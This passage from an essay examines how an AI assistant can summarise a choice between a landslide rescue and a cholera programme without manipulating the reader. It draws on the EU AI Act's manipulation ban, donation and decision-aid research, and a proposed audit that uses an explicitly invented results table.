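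The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) exclude lawful persuasion from the Act's prohibitions. Such persuasion can appeal to emotion as long as it is transparent and gives people accurate and relevant information. The prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Commission approved a draft of the guidelines two days later, and the final version is dated 29 July 2025. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, describes the guidelines as non-binding, so a court could interpret the prohibitions differently.

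The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intention. If intention were required, the ban would be hard to apply to an assistant that had picked up a habit in training. The report also describes the article's target as subtle manipulation that people don't notice, which is close to the hidden-influence account.

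The version with no numbers plausibly breaches the ban, but the other four probably don't. The typical story, the numbers-last version and the most upsetting story all give the officer the full figures, so a regulator would struggle to show that they appreciably impaired an informed decision. An officer who asks for a one-sided appeal after reading the figures is informed too.

Even then, the regulator would have to prove that the summary changed the decision, and the charity experiments give little reason to assume that it did. The harm condition is also uncertain. If the whole grant went to the rescue because of the missing figures, 48 fewer people would survive than if it had gone to the cholera programme. The Act covers harm to people other than the one deceived, so the cholera patients could count. But cholera would kill them, and the summary would only have diverted money that might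 have saved them. A court would have to decide whether a decision that deprives people of help causes them harm.

If Rosa's story moved the whole grant the other way, Ana and Mateo would die and 50 other people would live. The article has no formula for weighing those lives against each other. Its harm threshold is better suited to a system that talks someone into ruining their finances than to one that sways a choice between two good causes. A developer who wants fair summaries therefore needs a stricter standard than the article's.

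### Whether a feeling can fit a number

Noggle's standard for emotions and Anthropic's phrase "accurate and relevant" both suggest that an emotional appeal is legitimate if the emotion fits the facts. This simple test is somewhat attractive even to people who doubt that emotions are perceptions of value. It allows an assistant to make the officer sad about a trapped boy, but not afraid of catching cholera from a district 5,000 miles away. It also explains why making people feel guilty is sometimes fair. If Tonya were planning something seriously wrong, Irving might not be manipulating her by making her feel guilty about it.

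But all five versions of the summary pass. Pity suits Mateo's situation whether or not the officer has read about the 50 lives, and horror suits what happened to Rosa. The version with no numbers still hides the most important difference between the two grants. A feeling can also fit the facts and still make it harder to do a job well. A surgeon operating on a child has good reason to fear for her, but will probably operate better without thinking about it.

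The test might work better if emotions could fit numbers as well as events. Feelings don't grow in proportion to numbers, so the fit can't be exact, but a weaker requirement is that a feeling should change in the right direction when the number does. If readers cared just as much about funding a programme that saved 5 lives as one that saved 50, their concern would fit the disease but not the number of people it threatens. Some feelings do meet the weaker requirement. Hagman and colleagues, for example, found slightly more compassion for eight children than for one.

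People can also have feelings about a number itself once they know what to compare it with. A nurse whose ward usually loses two patients a month will be alarmed by a month with ten deaths, and her alarm fits the number because she knows what is normal. Similarly, the officer may feel nothing about a cost of $50,000 per life, but some dismay on reading that saving one life from the landslide costs as much as saving 25 from cholera.

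Such feelings are still an unreliable way to rank options. Ten deaths in that ward, which normally has 2, are 8 more than usual. If a country that normally has 1,000 deaths a month from some disease has 1,010, that is 10 more than usual, but hardly anyone would be alarmed. People's alarm depends on how unusual a number is, which doesn't always match how many lives are lost. This effect is related to proportion dominance, and a writer could exploit it by choosing whichever comparison makes the problem they care about look worst.

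So emotion can fit a number loosely, but not well enough to replace it. The fit test needs two additions before it can distinguish the five versions. First, a reader choosing between options that help different numbers of people must have those numbers. Second, a story that represents a group must be typical of it, or the assistant must explain that it isn't. With these additions, the version with no numbers fails, and so does Rosa's story unless the assistant labels it as exceptional. The requested appeal passes because the officer has already read the figures.

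The version with the numbers last passes too, perhaps wrongly. Any fault would lie in how it directs attention, for which Noggle's account has a separate standard. Attention is easier to test than the fit of an emotion, because researchers could use the recall test proposed earlier for comparing summaries. If officers who read the numbers last remembered them just as well and divided the money the same way, it would be hard to argue that the order had manipulated anyone.

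## How a summary can keep scale visible

An assistant can state every figure honestly and still leave the officer with little sense of how much more 50 lives are than 2. Writers can try to prevent this with comparisons, pictures and well-chosen stories. The evidence for these methods is uneven, and some methods that suit a choice between charities would mislead a patient considering an operation.

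### Showing the options side by side

The best evidence on comparison comes from Erlandsson, who ran ten studies with 9,187 people. Participants read about imaginary medical projects that could each treat a few patients. Some rated a single project from 0 to 100. Others saw two side by side, rated both and divided a budget between them. The rest had to choose one of the two.

Two of the studies set a project that would treat one identified patient against a project that would treat three unidentified ones:

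| | Children with cancer: 1 identified | Children with cancer: 3 unidentified | COVID-19: 1 identified | COVID-19: 3 unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating when seen alone | 80 | 80 | 56 | 60 |
| Rating side by side | 63 | 87 | 49 | 77 |
| Share of the budget | 31% | 69% | 28% | 72% |
| Share of people choosing it | 13% | 87% | 13% | 87% |

People who saw only one project hardly responded to the number of patients, but those who saw both strongly preferred treating three patients to treating one, even when the one was identified. They also divided the budget almost in proportion to the number of patients (an exactly proportional split would have been 25% and 75%). Identity still mattered when both projects had three patients, with 73% of people in the cancer study and 65% in the COVID-19 study choosing the identified ones.

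So the officer could read about Mateo and still give the 50 due weight if the summary compares the two grants properly. But no real money was at stake in the studies, and Erlandsson excluded people who couldn't repeat the details of the projects, so the results describe readers who had taken in the figures. An officer who skims might respond less to them.

Comparison can also bring out preferences unrelated to number. People who saw only one project gave almost the same rating to treating four patients now as to treating six in a year. When others had to choose between the two projects, 80% chose to treat four patients now. The landslide rescue is more urgent than the cholera programme, so comparing them may draw attention to urgency as well as to the numbers. Considering urgency isn't necessarily a mistake, because another donor could still help the cholera district next month.

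How the assistant asks for a decision also matters. People who could give equal ratings or split a budget evenly showed no preference between treating six women and treating six men, but 77.5% of those who had to choose one group picked the women. An assistant that asks the officer "Which one?" may push them into a preference they would not show if asked "How would you divide the money?"

### When to give a denominator

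Writing "50 of 40,000 people" may be more informative than "50 people", but this kind of detail greatly lowered people's ratings of aid projects in Erlandsson's studies. People who saw only one project rated treating 6 patients out of 6 at 79 and treating 6 out of 100 at 44. When people saw both, the gap narrowed to 80 against 57. People also rated treating 4 out of 4 above treating 6 out of 100 when they saw the two together, although a small majority chose to treat the six when they had to pick.

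A table that listed "2 of 2" for the landslide and "50 of 40,000" for cholera could lead the officer to undervalue the cholera programme. The comparison of lives saved should give only 2 and 50. The district's population should appear in a separate sentence about each resident's risk, for readers who think individual risk matters.

A patient who reads that "three people had serious complications" learns little about the risk without knowing whether 10 people or 10,000 had the operation. Guidance from PIF, a British organisation for people who produce health information, recommends giving both the good and the bad outcome, for example that treatment succeeds for 97 out of 100 patients and fails for 3. An assistant comparing two operations should give both risks out of 100, since people misjudge risks when the denominators differ.

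Test results need more care because they involve two different denominators. A summary can make both clear by using natural frequencies, which are counts from one group of people at every stage. Suppose that 10 people in every 1,000 have a disease. A test detects 9 of those 10, but it also gives a positive result for 50 of the 990 healthy people. Of the 59 people who test positive, 9 have the disease, or about 15%. A patient who had read only that the test "detects 90% of cases" might think a positive result meant they almost certainly had the disease.

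An assistant should choose a few figures that bear on the decision and leave other details for later questions. *The Power of Numeric Evidence in Science Communication*, a review in a psychology journal, reports that numbers can improve understanding and trust and stop people from overestimating risks, but it warns against giving people numbers they can't easily use. PIF also cites research suggesting that leaving out redundant death rates can make risks clearer.

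### Comparisons for unfamiliar numbers

The officer can compare 50 with 2, but someone reading about a single disaster has nothing to compare the death toll with. In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) tested "perspectives", short sentences that explain a number using a ratio, a rank or a change of unit. Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018), in *To Put That in Perspective*, give the example that 695,000 square kilometres is about the size of Texas. They report that perspectives can help people understand unfamiliar numbers, but point out that a writer has many comparisons to choose from.

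A writer who wants to alarm or reassure readers can exploit that choice. In a country of 50 million, 5,000 flood deaths are 0.01% of the population, but they might also be ten times the previous year's toll. A reasonable rule is to compare deaths with other deaths from the same cause, and to use the same kind of comparison for every disaster. The research on perspectives is about comprehension, so it doesn't show whether readers' concern would grow in proportion to the toll.

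### What medicine has learned about stories

Doctors and psychologists have argued for years about whether to include patients' stories in decision aids, which are leaflets, videos and websites that help people choose between treatments. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration, founded in 2003, drew up a 74-item checklist for judging these aids. The checklist left out only one of 12 areas, patients' stories, because the evidence conflicted (Stacey and Volk, 2021, *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*).

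The collaboration's later reviews explain the hesitation. Bekker, Winterbottom and colleagues (2013), in *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?*, found 13 studies that compared decision aids with and without a story, and in all 13 the story changed people's judgments or decisions. But when both versions contained similar information, people learned roughly the same amount from each. Readers of written aids were more likely to choose what the storyteller had chosen.

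Pictograms, which use small symbols to represent a quantity, helped to counter the influence of patients' anecdotes in a study of angina treatments, but a summary table did not in a study of kidney dialysis. Two studies of different illnesses can't show which format is best, but they are a reason to doubt that a table is enough to counter anecdotes.

In *Do Personal Stories Make Patient Decision Aids More Effective?*, Shaffer, Brodney and colleagues (2021) reviewed another 170 articles and again declined to make stories a required part of decision aids, but they thought some kinds might be more suitable than others. A story about how a treatment turned out can sway people when the options are evenly balanced. A story about what the treatment is like, or how someone chose, may help more. In a decision aid for early breast cancer, stories about choosing led people to spend longer looking for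 information, and stories about the experience made them feel better informed.

A meta-analysis, *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids* (2016), concluded that patients' stories reduced the quality of decisions. According to Shaffer and colleagues, it found that stories were associated with more "decisional conflict", meaning people felt less sure what to do, and had no clear effect on knowledge. Feeling less sure is an odd measure of a bad decision, because an officer who reads about both Mateo and a child with cholera ought to find the choice harder than one who reads only about Mateo.

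Who appears in the stories matters as well. *Risks and Benefits of Web-Based Patient Narratives* (2020) cites a study in which decision aids tended to feature patients who were happy with how their treatment had gone. It recommends warning readers about this bias and choosing stories that cover the whole range of experience. Shaffer and colleagues describe an experiment on home births in which comments from several points of view did not change people's opinions, but one-sided comments did, particularly when they included personal stories.

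A few patients' stories can't fairly represent the odds of an operation that succeeds for 97 patients out of 100. Describing one success and one failure makes the odds look even, while describing only a success hides the risk. Luis can represent the cholera patients because his illness was typical, but a patient facing an operation needs the figures.

### Why giving both can lower donations

One compromise is to give readers both statistics and details about individual people. *From Statistics to Individuals* (2026), a paper on interactive charts, suggests that showing the extent of a crisis along with personal details of its victims may partly solve the problem of relating to people in data. But when Elsie Lee-Robbins and Eytan Adar tested a combination of the two in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, it raised less money than either one alone.

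One study analysed the responses of 460 people who had each watched a video of about five and a half minutes on a drought affecting 7 million people in Somalia. One video used charts, another used photographs and stories of individual Somalis, and a third used half of each. Viewers could then donate any part of a $2 bonus. On average, they gave $1.02 after the stories, $0.86 after the charts and $0.75 after the mixture.

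Only the difference between the stories and the mixture was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore evidence that replacing half the stories with charts reduced donations, but it does not establish that adding stories to charts reduced them. In the original experiment with Rokia, the letter that combined her story with figures raised slightly more than the figures alone. Lee-Robbins and Adar suggest that their mixed video may have been harder to follow because it switched between people and data several times. A written summary can give the figures once and then turn to the people, though nobody has shown that this would solve the problem.

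This result gives charities a reason to be cautious about mixing charts with stories when they ask for donations. It is much weaker evidence about whether viewers understood the scale of the drought. The number of people in need gave viewers no reason to donate more, since it didn't change what $2 could buy. All three videos also described the same drought, so the experiment couldn't measure whether donations changed with the number of victims.

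About 30% of viewers donated their whole bonus, and 35% donated nothing. Religion and political views predicted how much viewers donated, but skill with numbers and charts did not. Lee-Robbins and Adar didn't ask viewers to recall any figures.

*Assessing Affective Objectives for Communicative Visualizations* (Lee-Robbins and Adar, 2026), a companion paper on the same videos, comes a little closer to measuring understanding. Viewers identified the topics covered about equally well, scoring 81% after the charts, 79% after the stories and 78% after the mixture. They also rated the crisis about equally important, at between 3.86 and 3.96 out of 5. These measures barely differed between the videos, although donations did. But viewers could remember that a video was about drought without grasping how many people the drought affected.

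Lee-Robbins and Adar say that a designer might prefer the charts for informing a board of directors, even if the charts bring in less money. The officer, whose budget is already fixed, is in much the same position as a board member.

### Defaults for three tasks

This evidence supports different defaults for different tasks. By default, a **disaster report** should say what happened and how many people it affected, give one comparison, and then describe a typical victim. The flat account of the 312 villagers could become this, if about 4,300 people had lived in the village and half were male:

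> Soldiers shot 312 men and boys over two days in a village in the northern district. That is about one in seven of the men and boys who lived there. Most of the dead were of working age, like Ilie, a bus driver with two daughters. About 4,000 people have fled.

The count comes before the ratio because the same number of killings would be a smaller fraction of a larger town's population. Slovic might prefer to open with Ilie, since numbers attract little attention, and Bloom might leave him out. Either version would be defensible as long as the death toll is prominent, because readers of the report don't have to choose between victims.

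For a **personal health risk**, scale means probability. The assistant should give each option's good and bad outcomes out of the same number of people, over the same period, and offer a patient's story only if the user wants to know what a treatment is like. In studies that Bekker and colleagues reviewed, stories made people more interested in cancer screening and more afraid of cancer. People who run screening campaigns could therefore object that limiting stories wastes a chance to save lives. But a higher screening rate doesn't prove that people made better decisions, and an assistant answering one person's question isn't running a campaign. A better objection is that figures can't convey what it is like to live with dialysis. Describing daily life on each type of dialysis would meet that objection without implying anything about the odds.

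For a **choice between causes**, the assistant should compare what the same amount of money would do for each, in the same units, and give human detail about both or neither. It should then say which option best fits each aim the user might have. Taurek would reject using the totals to decide. Soares would probably find it too timid to match options to aims, and want the assistant to recommend the cholera programme. An assistant can do that once the user says they want to save as many lives as possible.

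These defaults should give way when the user needs something else:

| The user | Disaster report | Personal health risk | Choice between causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for an emotional appeal | Open with one victim, but keep the toll | Write it, with the real risk included | Write it for the chosen cause, and give the comparison outside the letter |
| Is grieving | Talk about the person who died, and leave the toll until the user asks | Ask whether the user wants figures now | Help with the gift the user has in mind |
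| Has priorities that aren't proportional | Start with the people the user cares about, but keep the total | Start with the outcome the user most wants to avoid, but keep the others | Rank by the user's priorities, and state once what this costs in lives |

Suppose a woman whose son died of leukaemia wants to give $5,000 in his memory to a leukaemia charity. The assistant can help her find one that uses money well. Someone who counts every life equally could object that bed nets might save a child, and that the woman's grief doesn't weaken that child's claim to help. But she would be spending her own money, like Ana's brother, and she hasn't asked where it would do the most good. If the officer were grieving, the assistant could be gentler about when and how it gave the figures, but the officer would still need them before spending other people's money.

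If a foundation gives priority to people in immediate danger, the assistant should tell its officer that this could mean 48 fewer survivors. It should say this only once, because repeating the number in every reply would be nagging. People who receive a fundraising letter may never see the comparison, so the assistant can open the letter with Mateo but shouldn't imply that the rescue is the cheapest way to save a life.

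### The landslide and cholera summary rewritten

Suppose that the cholera planners think the true number of lives saved lies between 20 and 90. The assistant could then send the officer this:

> For $100,000, the cholera programme should save about 50 lives and the landslide rescue should save 2. Each dot is one life.  
> Cholera: ●●●●●●●●●● ●●●●●●●●●● ●●●●●●●●●● ●●●●●●●●●● ●●●●●●●●●●  
> Landslide: ●●  
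> Saving a life costs about $2,000 through the cholera programme and $50,000 through the rescue. The figure of 50 is the planners' estimate, not a trial result, and they expect the true number to be between 20 and 90. Ana Reyes and her six-year-old son, Mateo, have been under the rubble of their home since Tuesday night. Rescuers can hear Mateo calling. Without the rescue, both will almost certainly die. Nobody can say whose lives the cholera programme would save. It would cut the average resident's risk of death by about 1 in 800. Luis, who is seven, was a typical patient. He fell ill one morning last month and could not stand by evening, but he went home after three days of treatment. If the foundation wants to save the most lives, the cholera programme is the better choice. If it gives priority to people who face almost certain death, it could reasonably choose the rescue. How would you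 like to divide the money?

The number of lives comes first because knowing it makes every later sentence easier for the officer to judge. The summary uses dots because pictograms countered the influence of anecdotes in the angina study. Those pictograms showed the benefits of treatments, so it's a guess that rows of dots will work for a choice between grants. Designers have also tried drawing a separate mark for each person to make viewers more generous. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* describes the effect as very small at best, but here the dots only have to make 50 look like more than 2.

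The range keeps the officer from treating 50 as a promise. It also makes the decision easier, since even 20 lives would be ten times as many as the rescue would save. The summary leaves out the district's population of 40,000 so that 50 doesn't seem negligible. The 1 in 800 figure gives the same information in the form that matters to someone like Frick, and the officer can always ask how many people live there, although a critic could call the omission selective.

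Ana and Mateo stay in the summary because the officer should know who will die if the money goes elsewhere. Both stories are in the third person. Bekker and colleagues report that first-person stories tend to be about twice as persuasive, so quoting Ana but not Luis's family would bias the comparison. The stories are still unequal in one way, since Luis is safe at home and Mateo is not. Replacing Luis with a child who died would make the stories more equal but would misrepresent the typical patient.

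At the end of the summary, the assistant follows the rule to inform and not persuade, but still says which option the evidence supports for each aim. It asks how to divide the money because a forced choice can create a preference the officer didn't already have. If the officer wants to split the money, the assistant should find out whether half a grant would pay for half a rescue, which it doesn't know. If the officer has time for only two sentences, the assistant should keep the ones that give the lives saved and the costs.

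### Auditing an assistant

Nobody has tested this summary on readers, so a developer shouldn't assume that it works. Auditors could check by changing the files the assistant receives and measuring how its summaries affect readers.

In one part of the audit, the developer changes which person's story is told vividly. One set of files describes Mateo vividly and gives only basic facts about cholera, while the other describes Luis vividly and gives only basic facts about the landslide. Both sets contain the same figures and state that rescuers know Ana and Mateo are alive, so changing the story doesn't remove evidence. The assistant writes many summaries from each set, since a single one could be a fluke. Each reader sees only one summary because, as Lee-Robbins and Adar warn, seeing one version can affect how people respond to the next. Readers then divide $100,000 and recall, without the text,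 how many lives each grant would save.

In the other part, the developer multiplies the number of lives the cholera programme would save by 100, from 50 to 5,000, and leaves the landslide figure at 2. If both were multiplied, the ratio would still be 25 to 1, and the developer couldn't tell whether readers who divided the money in the same way were ignoring the numbers or using them correctly. These files leave out budgets and prices because readers might copy them. New groups of readers name the largest grant the cholera programme deserves, with no upper limit, and the developer calculates the scale elasticity.

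Here is an invented result for an assistant that hasn't adopted the new format:

| | Vivid story about the landslide | Vivid story about cholera |
|---|---|---|
| Typical recalled figure for the 50 lives | 25 | 45 |
| Average amount given to cholera | $58,000 | $82,000 |
| Typical largest grant for 50 lives | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Typical largest grant for 5,000 lives | $600,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Scale elasticity | ln 4 / ln 100 = 0.30 | ln 8 / ln 100 = 0.45 |

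Moving the story shifts $24,000 between the two grants, even though the figures and risks stay the same. At the costs in the files, that money would save 12 people from cholera or an expected 0.48 people from the landslide. Readers are also less sensitive to scale when the vivid story is about the landslide.

The developer should compare the columns rather than look at how far each elasticity falls below 1. Some readers will agree with Taurek or Frick, and others will doubt that any foundation could afford 100 times as much. But if the developer assigns readers to groups at random, each group should have about the same share of these readers, so their views can't easily explain why the answers change when the story moves.

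Readers of the landslide story remembered the cholera programme as saving only half as many lives as it would, so the assistant may have put the number where it was easy to miss or left it out of some summaries. The developer could test this by adopting the new format and running the audit again. That would be better than reanalysing only the readers who remembered 50, because they may be more careful people in general, which would spoil the comparison. The developer could also try changing the assistant's instructions, since a prompt about cost-effectiveness changed how models gave away money in Raiyan's experiments.

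Suppose that readers in both groups now remember about 50 lives, but those who read the vivid story about the landslide still give $5,000 less to cholera. The developer would first need to check whether that difference was due to chance. If individual answers had a standard deviation of $30,000, the test would need about 565 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. If the difference was real, the story would be affecting how much readers give even when they know the figures, and the developer would have to decide whether that is acceptable.
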